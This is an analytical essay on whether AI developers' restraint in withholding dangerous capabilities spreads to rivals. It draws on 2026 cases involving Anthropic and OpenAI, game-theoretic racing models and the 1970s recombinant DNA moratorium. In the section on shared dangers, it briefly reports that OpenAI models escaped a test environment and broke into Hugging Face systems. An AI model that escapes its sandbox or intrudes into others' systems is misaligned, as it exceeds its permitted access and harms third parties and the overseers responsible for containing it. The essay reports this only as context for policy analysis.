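# When one AI developer withholds a dangerous capability: what makes competitors follow

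## What it means for one developer's restraint to spread

People who work on powerful technologies sometimes build something, or learn how to build it, and then decide it is too dangerous to release, publish or develop further. Biologists have done this with experiments on viruses, and technology companies have done it with facial recognition and AI models. Such a decision protects the public only until someone else supplies the same thing, so its effect depends heavily on how competitors respond. Some also hold back, some carry on as before, and some start supplying what was withheld.

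It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that it would give its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and a close rival, seemed to do the same almost at once. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a small set of companies, but Axios added that line to its 7 April story in an undated update. Axios published a fuller account, *Scoop* (2026), on 9 April and then had to correct it. According to the corrected version, OpenAI was preparing a cybersecurity product for selected partners, separate from its next general model, and it was unclear how OpenAI would release that model.

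Most of the dated evidence suggests that OpenAI did not hold back because Anthropic had, although the timing fits that explanation. OpenAI had opened a programme for vetted security professionals two months earlier, on 5 February, with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that day that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity on its own risk scale. GPT-5.4-Cyber followed on 14 April. Its announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), traced it to work going back to 2023 and did not mention Anthropic. The February date is stronger evidence than that omission, because companies seldom credit a rival.

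The two acts also differed in kind, since Anthropic kept a whole model from the public while OpenAI loosened an already public model's refusals for vetted defenders. OpenAI also said it expected its current type of safeguards to be enough for its next, more powerful models. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, described GPT-5.4-Cyber as OpenAI's answer to Mythos, but admitted that he had missed the February programme. Anthropic's announcement may have changed the timing or size of OpenAI's expansion, but no public evidence settles whether it did.

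### The terms

A frontier developer is a company that can build AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI models, defines the term more narrowly as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A relative definition works better than a fixed computing threshold for studying whether restraint spreads, because the competitors that matter are those that could soon produce the same capability.

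A developer withholds something when it could release, publish or continue it but decides not to, because it judges the capability dangerous. The reason is often the hardest part of this definition to establish. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be stronger than Mythos and that it had no plans to release. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). By that account, Model 2 is ordinary research rather than withholding. Mythos Preview does count, because Anthropic gave the danger as its reason. But Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous abilities, told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make that version generally available.

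One developer's restraint spreads when competitors adopt similar restraint at least partly because the first developer did. A competitor that benefits from the safety this restraint provides without holding back itself is free-riding.

Restraint becomes a norm when most competitors practise it, expect it of one another and face some penalty for abandoning it, so one conspicuous act is not enough. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* noted that no major developer had deemed a system too dangerous for the public since OpenAI temporarily held back GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. If that decision had created a norm, some developer would have had occasion to follow it in the seven years between.

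A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. Developers publish these thresholds in responsible scaling policies (companies use various names for them), which link each level to the safeguards it requires. Some of the policies include a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them. METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine have conditions for halting a model's release, eight have conditions for halting its development, and six have both.

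### Four things a developer can hold back

A developer can withhold a paper or a product, limit its customers, or hold back a research programme. These choices differ in how much the developer gives up and how much a rival can see, and a rival cannot copy restraint it does not know about.

A company usually gives up least when it withholds publication of a method or finding, because it loses some credit but little revenue. (An academic scientist, whose career depends on publishing, gives up much more.) But this restraint is almost invisible, because outsiders can't tell an unpublished result from no result. A developer can partly remedy this by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the document it is withholding. The hash reveals nothing of the contents, but once the document appears, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the developer had that text when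 it published the hash. As Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains, the company did this when it announced Mythos Preview, withholding the details of many software flaws that nobody had yet repaired but publishing a hash of them.

Withholding a trained model costs more, since the developer has already paid for the training and forgoes the sales. An unreleased model can still help its owner build the next one, as Anthropic's staff used Model 2 "heavily" for coding and for generating data. It may also still be dangerous. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a report on staff at both companies who feared that their strongest models were too unsafe to release.

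Rivals learn of an unreleased model mainly if its developer chooses to tell them. California's law does little to change this. It requires a developer to publish a report when it makes a new frontier model available to outsiders. If a large developer uses the model only internally, it sends summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments to a state office, but the law exempts those summaries from public-records requests.

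Restricted access means giving a model only to vetted users rather than the public. Staged release, a related practice, puts out weaker versions first and stronger ones later, with time between them to watch for harm. Restricting access costs a developer less than withholding a model entirely because the vetted users can pay. Anthropic, for example, set a price for Mythos Preview that would apply once its free credits ran out. Such programmes are public, but it is hard to tell from their names how much a developer is withholding. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two tiers that OpenAI offered defenders in August 2026. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary model answered 1.5% of advanced cybersecurity requests, the version in the lower tier answered 2%, and the specialised model in the higher tier answered 95%. On such requests, a rival that copied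 only the lower tier would give vetted users little more than the public gets.

A developer gives up the most when it stops further development, because it loses the future product, the internal use of it and perhaps its place in the race. The industry calls deliberately slowing the development of more capable models "pacing", as distinct from delaying their release. OpenAI's policy sets separate thresholds for release and development. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, whereas one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer has slowed down. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security, and a competitor would have had few other ways to find out.

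### Four routes to matching behaviour

Suppose that two developers do end up holding back the same thing. They can have got there in at least four ways.

A second developer may imitate the first because the first's decision taught it something about the danger, because it would look reckless by comparison, or because the first supplied a workable model to copy. Anthropic plainly hoped for this in April 2026, when it invited other AI companies to join it in setting standards for the industry. Only imitation counts as spread in the strict sense, and it is the hardest to prove, since it requires showing that the second developer would otherwise have behaved differently.

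Developers can also respond separately to the same danger. Frontier models tend to gain similar abilities within months of one another, so several companies may reach their own thresholds at about the same time. A single incident can also prompt several developers to act. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the incident started a broader shift in thinking across the laboratories. This kind of restraint lasts only if developers agree about the danger, and in August they did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its model work days after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

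A third party, such as a funder, a large customer or a government, can also pressure several developers into holding back, whether or not they pay attention to each other. By June 2026 the US government had become involved in deciding who got frontier models, and the investors and executives in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions. The same kind of pressure can punish restraint. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused the US Defense Department on safety grounds, and the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but a customer that can find another supplier within a day has little reason to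 accept a refusal.

Finally, developers can agree explicitly. The agreement may be a moratorium (a halt, usually temporary, to a kind of research) or a common rule (a limit that binds every competitor at once), but many agreements are looser. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so two signatories can keep the promise and behave differently. The UK government announced that the companies would publish their safety frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty, and by December 2025 METR had found twelve published policies.

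Although only imitation counts as spread, the other routes can also turn one company's act into a norm. Responsible scaling policies partly became a norm this way. The first was published voluntarily in September 2023, several companies followed, and the Seoul commitments made publication a shared promise. In 2025 California found that the major developers had already made such documents an industry best practice, though not all of them reported enough. It required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with civil penalties for violations. The law still let each developer decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

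### Questions to put to each case

The same six questions apply to a halt in virus research and to an unreleased language model.

1. Who moved first, and at what cost? Cheap restraint is easy to copy but says little about how seriously the developer takes the danger. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the organisations testing Mythos Preview. It also got a great deal of attention: Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else".

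2. Who followed, how soon, and in what form? OpenAI's product came a week after Anthropic's announcement, but OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals where Anthropic had admitted about 40 organisations. An OpenAI researcher said in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, which sounds more like a criticism of Anthropic's approach than an imitation of it.

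3. Had they planned it anyway? The best evidence is a document from before the first developer's announcement, such as OpenAI's post of 5 February. What a company says afterwards about its own motives is worth less.

4. Who did not follow? One competitor may be enough to undo the restraint of all the others, above all if it puts out an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, so that nobody can later withdraw access. Sometimes part of the capability is already loose. Researchers at the security firm Aisle found within a day of the Mythos announcement that widely available models could detect some of the same flaws.

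5. How long did it last? Graham expected other companies to release models with similar powers in six to 18 months. A developer with that expectation is buying time for defenders to repair their software, and it can succeed even if no rival ever joins it.

6. What ended it? A developer may finish the safeguards it was waiting for, or a rival's release may make waiting pointless, or commercial pressure may build up. Restraint can also shrink into a cheaper form without quite ending. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026 over its hacking abilities. At the start of September, with both companies preparing to sell shares to the public, it said that it would soon release Astra broadly and limit only the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported.

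## What economic models predict when one competitor holds back

Economists study decisions like these as games, which list each competitor's choices and what each would get from every combination. Suppose two developers have built the same dangerous capability, and each must decide whether to release it without knowing what the other will do. If both withhold it, each gets a payoff of 4. If both release it, each gets 2, since they split the market and both suffer from the danger. A developer that withholds while its rival releases gets 0. These numbers are invented, and the outcome also depends on the payoff for releasing alone.

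| Own choice | Rival withholds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 4 | 0 |
| Release | 5 in a prisoner's dilemma, 3 in an assurance game | 2 |

If releasing alone yields 5, a developer does better by releasing whether it expects its rival to withhold (5 against 4) or to release (2 against 0). Both therefore release and get 2, although each would have got 4 if both had withheld. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Restraint can't spread in it, because a developer that convinces its rival it will withhold only assures the rival of getting 5 by releasing.

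If releasing alone yields 3, the best choice depends on q, the chance that the rival withholds. Withholding then yields 4q on average, while releasing yields 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so withholding is better when q is above two-thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, one where both developers withhold and one where both release, because neither developer would gain by changing its choice alone. In this game, one developer's restraint can spread without any agreement, provided it is visible and convincing enough to raise the other's estimate of q above two-thirds.

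*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, separates two motives for defecting. "Greed" is what a player gains by defecting when its partner cooperates, and "fear" is what it saves by defecting when its partner also defects. Fear is 2 in both games above, while greed is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and −1 in the assurance game. Reassuring a player that its partner will cooperate addresses fear but not greed.

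Free-riding, the case driven by greed, tends to get worse as the number of competitors grows. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) summarises the classic reasoning that with more competitors, each one's restraint adds less to its own safety, while the temptation to free-ride stays just as large.

### Which game a market resembles

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when one game becomes the other. They model two countries, but the reasoning also applies to companies. The winner gets A and the loser gets a smaller amount, B. If both move at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of winning drops to x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either lowers both sides' payoffs by c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

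Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also reduces the country's payoff by c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and an assurance game if it is smaller. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma when c is 1 and an assurance game when c is 3.

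Once the rival has accelerated, the danger no longer affects the careful developer's choice, because both developers incur c whatever it does. Holding back loses it the race without making anyone safer. This fairly describes a capability that one open-weight release would make available to everyone. It fits less well where each additional seller adds some risk, because a developer that holds back then still reduces the total.

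Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five market conditions that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to a value in the table above. High trust means a high q. A large shared gain from cooperating raises the 4, and a heavy shared loss when nobody cooperates lowers the 2. A small advantage from defecting while others cooperate reduces the 5 to a 3. Low exposure, meaning that a developer loses little if nobody reciprocates, raises the 0. Restricting access also raises this payoff, because vetted customers still pay. If it rises from 0 to 1, the trust required in the assurance game falls from two-thirds to one-half.

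The advantage of going first may also be smaller than developers assume. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait for the rules to settle. Drug companies also want to be first, but they don't generally compete by cutting safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation and liability make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. AI developers pay for less because their customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, many of the people harmed would not be customers, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

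*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is less attractive than its advocates believe. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma between nations in which the payoff is 4 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint. It then lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3, because rivals could steal or copy the leader's models before its lead became decisive, and concludes that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But even with these payoffs, a government never does worse by racing than by holding back. The two choices have the same payoff if the rival holds back, and racing has the higher payoff (1 against 0) if the rival races.

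The better argument for holding back is that the rival's choice isn't fixed. A country that races persuades others that they must race too, so holding back makes them less likely to do so. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural support for this. Players in the experiment adjusted to what their opponent had done in the previous round, which they would have had no reason to do if unsafe development were always the best choice. They also chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, which is a problem for a leader that hopes to set an example, because every competitor it wants to influence is behind it.

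### A shared danger and a prize for speed

Developers can slow down by degrees, but a two-by-two table only lets them "withhold" or "release". *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the choice of how much to slow down. Three AI laboratories each decide what share of their computing power to spend on research that makes models more capable. They do so during a "takeoff period", which runs from a model that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes his main figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the laboratories put half their computing power into research, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

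In the model, delay reduces risk because safety research continues in the meantime, so people know more about controlling each new level of capability when it arrives. Delay also adds risk, because each extra month is another month with dangerous models in use, but in Gan's main case the reduction is larger. Gan measures the net benefit by how much a one-month delay by all laboratories would cut the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. A laboratory's "hurdle" is the smallest cut for which it will accept the delay.

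1. The hazard is shared. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out what all three own, so even a selfish laboratory has some reason to slow down.

2. Delay postpones profits. Gan sets the discount rate, r, at 0.25% a month, so a month's delay costs a laboratory 0.25% of its stake.

3. Delay also hurts a laboratory's chance of winning a prize, which is commercial leadership at the end. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by a factor that depends on κ, the sensitivity of the contest. With κ at 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by 2.5. When the three are level, falling a month behind lowers a laboratory's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth one and a half times its expected stake, so this costs it another 2.5%.

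4. A month's delay therefore costs the laboratory 2.75% of its stake. But by waiting alone it removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by waiting together. It will wait only if the full cut is three times 2.75%, which is about 8.3%.

For N laboratories, the hurdle is Nr + κ(N−1)π, where r is the discount rate and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to own at the end (half, in Gan's main case). With three laboratories, the first term is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%, for a total of 8.25%. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for every laboratory, no laboratory gains on another and the whole cut in hazard counts. The hurdle is then just the discount rate, 0.25%, about one thirty-third of its level in the race.

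The outcomes are correspondingly far apart.

| Situation in Gan's main case | Computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three laboratories race | 50% | 75% |
| One nearly stops, two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan's formula also separates free-riding from competitive pressure. Of the 8.3%, 0.25 points come from impatience, 0.5 from free-riding (each laboratory ignores the danger its speed creates for the others), and 7.5 from the contest. Free-riding adds little directly, but it also multiplies the effect of the contest, because a laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives every private gain from speed three times the weight. How much each explains therefore depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the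 contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule, while removing it after free-riding closes only 39%, for an average of 65%.

Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, assumed how dangerous that is, and then chose the value of κ that would make them do it, so the size of the contest term was not measured. The 7.5% is the competitive pressure needed to make companies race that fast if they agree the danger is 75%. Companies that think the danger is much smaller would need less pressure.

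In Gan's second calibration, which assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month and the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%, so free-riding becomes the larger cause. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, impatience and free-riding are enough to push the laboratories beyond the assumed speed without any contest. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%, although the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general one. A competitor that doesn't follow another's restraint may therefore want the prize, or it may just not believe in the danger.

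### What one laboratory achieves alone

If one of the three laboratories cuts its research to 0.06% of computing power, the level a common rule would require, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. If the laboratory cuts only to 10%, its rivals go to 46% and the risk falls to 68%. That is a similar share, 30%, of the reduction that a 10% limit on all three would achieve.

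The two rivals' response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points by which the risk fell. The rest comes directly from one laboratory nearly dropping out of the race. Gan treats the industry's hazard as the average of what the three laboratories produce, so the risk would have dropped to about 61% even if the rivals had carried on as before.

When one competitor holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But the race between those who remain is also tighter, so a month's head start changes their odds more, which is a reason to speed up. Gan finds that, for small amounts of restraint, rivals slow down if the ratio of the prize to the value each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins is greater than N(N−2), and speed up if it is smaller.

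With two laboratories the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. The threshold rises to 3 with three laboratories, 8 with four and 15 with five. Gan's main case has three laboratories and a ratio of exactly 3, so a small act of restraint gets no response and only a large one makes rivals slow down. When there are many laboratories, a leader's restraint can make the others speed up unless the prize is very large compared with what the losers keep.

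Adding competitors also makes the race riskier. With the same prize and technology, two laboratories would devote 11% of their computing power to research, at a 53% risk. Four would devote 95%, the model's maximum, at an 81% risk. A voluntary pledge by all of them to keep to the common-rule pace would not hold, because each could gain by speeding up. Gan expects no slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments from September 2026, because it leaves every company free to choose its own speed.

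### Rivals that can watch and respond

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses a speed once and keeps to it, so none can promise to slow down if another does, or threaten to speed up if another cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a steady rate, slower than a firm's top speed. There is no risk of disaster until the more advanced firm passes the level that safety has reached. After that, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

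The results fall into three regions, depending on how hazardous it is to exceed the safe level. To locate the boundaries between them, let the top speed be 1 and the speed at which safety advances be g. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

- Below (1−g)(α−β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not. This is no prisoner's dilemma, because both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. Any case for slowing down has to rest on harm to other people.
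- Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, racing and pacing are both stable. Inside this region both firms would earn more by pacing, but a firm whose rival will race regardless does better by racing too. It is an assurance game.
- Above (1−g)α, pacing is stable and an unconditional race is not. Even against a rival that never slows down, a leader gains by keeping to the safe level for a while.

The middle region is wider when β is larger, meaning each firm's progress takes more from the other, so expectations matter over a greater range of hazards. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing.

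The prisoner's dilemma disappears because each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. If one firm starts racing, its rival does too, so the first firm never gets the payoff for releasing alone. In one version of the agreement, both firms pace as long as both have always paced, and both race forever once either one races. The threat is believable in the middle region because racing is itself stable there.

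When one firm is ahead, it slows to the safe pace, or pauses if it is already above the safe level, while the follower races at full speed to catch up. Both hold back only once they are level. A rival that speeds up after a leader's pause is therefore not necessarily taking advantage of it, though an observer could not tell at that stage.

The leader gives up its lead because it expects the follower to stop eventually. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if the follower keeps racing, a leader that waited ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to make waiting the wrong choice. A leader already far above the safe level does not wait, because safety would take too long to catch up.

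Threats of this kind are also weaker when developers believe the race is almost over, because little time is left to carry them out. In a multi-round version of Abraham and colleagues' game, the race ends permanently once someone builds the decisive system. Cooperation is easier to sustain when that is unlikely to happen in any given round and when careful development brings large benefits in the meantime.

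### Hidden progress

Developers cannot see everything their rivals are doing. Anthropic, for example, used its Model 2 internally before outsiders knew of it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival knows nothing about it. A firm that secretly races throughout the lag gains a lead that its rival can never close, because both firms go at top speed once the lag ends.

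Suppose the profit rates, discount rate and speed of safety are the same as in the example of the waiting leader, with a constant hazard halfway between the two boundaries. The model's formulas then give a pacing firm 0.40 for each unit of initial profit. A firm that broke ranks would get 0.36 if its competitors could see it, but 0.44 if it could stay hidden indefinitely. Secrecy can therefore give a firm a reason to break ranks even when it would have none if observed.

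Throughout the middle region, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough. Pacing fails in the low-hazard region however short the lag is, and it can survive in the high-hazard region however long the lag is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by having evaluators such as METR work inside the companies. But this part of their model assumes that a capability creates neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it, which leaves out the risks of using an AI model internally and the help it can give in building the next one.

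An earlier, much-cited model seems to give the opposite result. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that the danger grows as teams know more about one another's abilities, and even about their own. In their model, each team has some level of ability and chooses how many precautions to take. The team with the highest score, ability minus precautions, builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster depends only on that team's precautions.

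In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster depends on what teams know about each other's ability and their own. Suppose two teams would mind losing to each other as much as they would mind a disaster, and their abilities can differ by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If neither team knows anyone's ability, the risk is zero, since cutting corners would probably not change who wins. If each knows only its own ability, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak will cut precautions for a chance to win. If each knows both abilities, the risk is 42%, because a team with a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. When teams mind losing less and ability matters little, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own ability, though total ignorance is still the safest.

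The two results differ because developers can use the information to enforce an agreement in only one of the models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team makes a single, final choice, so it can use what it learns only to judge how much risk to take, not to reward a rival's caution or punish its recklessness. Fudenberg and Koh's firms start from a known position and can respond at any time, so they can tell from a rival's progress whether it has kept to the agreed pace. Knowing how close a rival is can encourage developers to cut corners, but they can sustain an agreement if they know whether the rival is keeping to it. An evaluator's report is likely to contain both kinds of information, which suggests that openness helps most where developers already have some commitment to hold each other to.

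### Slower research and later release

Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's are mainly about how fast companies develop AI, whereas most of the restraint that developers have announced is about release. In Gan's model, a laboratory that withholds a finished AI system but continues its research has not slowed down. It creates the same hazard and has the same chance of winning the prize, so its rivals have no reason to change their pace. The laboratory might even speed up, because companies in the model divide computing power between customers, safety and research, and one with fewer customers can move some of their share to research.

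The model also leaves out factors that matter for a release decision. It does not count customer revenue in a laboratory's payoff, so a rival gains nothing by taking the business that a cautious developer turns away. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI during its development. If the worry is instead that criminals will use a hacking tool, delaying its release can do a great deal of good even if the race continues unchanged. The two-by-two games fit a release decision better, but their payoffs would have to be based on the particular market.

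Withholding can also make pacing harder. A developer that keeps a finished model to itself lengthens the lag during which its rivals can't see what it has. Withheld research findings have a similar effect in Gan's model, where laboratories that published every finding at once would slow to the common-rule pace of their own accord, since none of them could get ahead. (Gan notes that real publication is late and partial, and that it reaches foreign competitors too.)

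A developer can avoid part of this problem by describing a model without releasing it to the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Rivals then know roughly what exists. But they also know how far behind they are, and in the 2026 experiment the players who had fallen behind took the most risks.

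## Research moratoria in biology: recombinant DNA, bird flu and mirror life

A developer that announces what it is holding back also tells its rivals what is possible. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, learned this in the early 1970s. His laboratory was among the first to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from unrelated organisms, and in 1971 he gave up the experiment that most alarmed his colleagues. Within two years a nearby group had overtaken him, and other scientists were planning the experiment he had given up. Laboratories later held back together, but only after a public letter asked all of them to.

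### One laboratory stops

Berg wanted to know whether a virus could carry foreign genes into animal cells. He chose SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and planned to join its DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. He and his student Janet Mertz also meant to put the joined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so that the bacteria would copy it.

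On a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York in June 1971, Mertz described the plan to put the virus SV40 into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Pollack reminded Berg that SV40 makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and that he was proposing to put it into "a bug that grows in your gut". Berg consulted other scientists, some of whom thought certain experiments should wait until they knew more. That autumn he postponed the *E. coli* step, but his laboratory still joined the virus to the plasmid in a test tube in October and published the technique the following year.

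In 1972 Mertz and others found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so that pieces from different organisms join easily. Mertz used the enzyme to make the hybrid of virus and plasmid much more efficiently. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had put the hybrid into bacteria. She answered that she had destroyed it in a steam steriliser.

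Other researchers used the same enzyme on less worrying material. Stanley Cohen, in Stanford's genetics department, and Herbert Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), joined plasmids that carried antibiotic resistance, and by March 1973 bacteria were copying the joined plasmids. By October, John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with them to copy frog genes in bacteria, and Berg heard about it only afterwards. Yi argues that Berg's halt had inadvertently given Cohen and Boyer their opportunity.

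Berg may have given up less than this suggests. Cohen (2013), in *DNA cloning*, points out that Berg's team had inserted the virus into a gene that the plasmid needs to copy itself in bacteria, so the abandoned experiment might well have failed. Cohen has a stake in who gets credit for DNA cloning. Even if he is right, Berg did not know about the flaw when he stopped.

Once other laboratories knew that Cohen's plasmid worked, they asked him for it. Time's *Doomsday* reported that some of them wanted it for the same tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up two years earlier. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. His example had not persuaded them to leave the experiment alone, and may have taught them that it was worth trying.

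An early attempt to restrict access had also met resistance. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients acknowledged the possible hazards and took precautions. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and by then director of Cold Spring Harbor, told Lewis in person the ways he could force him to hand them over. Lewis sent samples the next month. NIH later made outside researchers sign a memorandum before receiving such viruses, but Fredrickson notes that a number of them did not comply.

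### A request to every laboratory

In June 1973 Boyer described his results with Cohen at a conference in New Hampshire. The next morning the scientists still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and to publish their request. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974. Berg remembered one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments.

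They did so that July. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

1. Making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless the combination already existed in nature.
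2. Joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids, or to other viral DNA that copies itself.

The letter limited the halt to certain experiments and asked scientists who wanted to put other animal DNA into bacteria to weigh their plans carefully. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early the next year. The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

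Berg's private decision had lacked several of these features. Scientists could now look up whether a planned experiment fell under the halt, and could expect a meeting within months to reconsider it. It also mattered who signed. Cohen recalls that the committee consisted mostly of tumour-virus experts until it also began to consider antibiotic resistance and brought in Cohen, Boyer and two other Stanford scientists who were already working with the new methods. The people best placed to do the deferred experiments were therefore promising not to do them. In an assurance game, where restraint depends on trust, the others need that kind of promise from the leaders.

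Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that the moratorium was "universally observed". Maxine Singer had co-chaired the New Hampshire meeting and helped to organise what followed. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* agrees, while noting that many scientists protested. Nobody inspected laboratories, so nobody could have known that every scientist complied. But Yi, who criticises much that came later and describes a breach of the later rules, reports no breach of the moratorium. There is also direct evidence that the moratorium changed what some people did. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, circulated a 16-page response promising to stop the experiments of the first type that he was already doing.

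The moratorium was also fairly easy to keep, because it lasted only seven months and left most of the field open. David Hogness and Ronald Davis, who had both signed the letter, carried on with permitted work. By the end of 1974, Hogness's group had confirmed that bacteria could copy fruit-fly genes, and Davis's had shown that a virus that infects bacteria could carry foreign DNA. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique that November, on behalf of Cohen and Boyer. None of this broke the moratorium, since the restraint that spread was much narrower than a halt to all genetic engineering.

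### From a halt to graded containment

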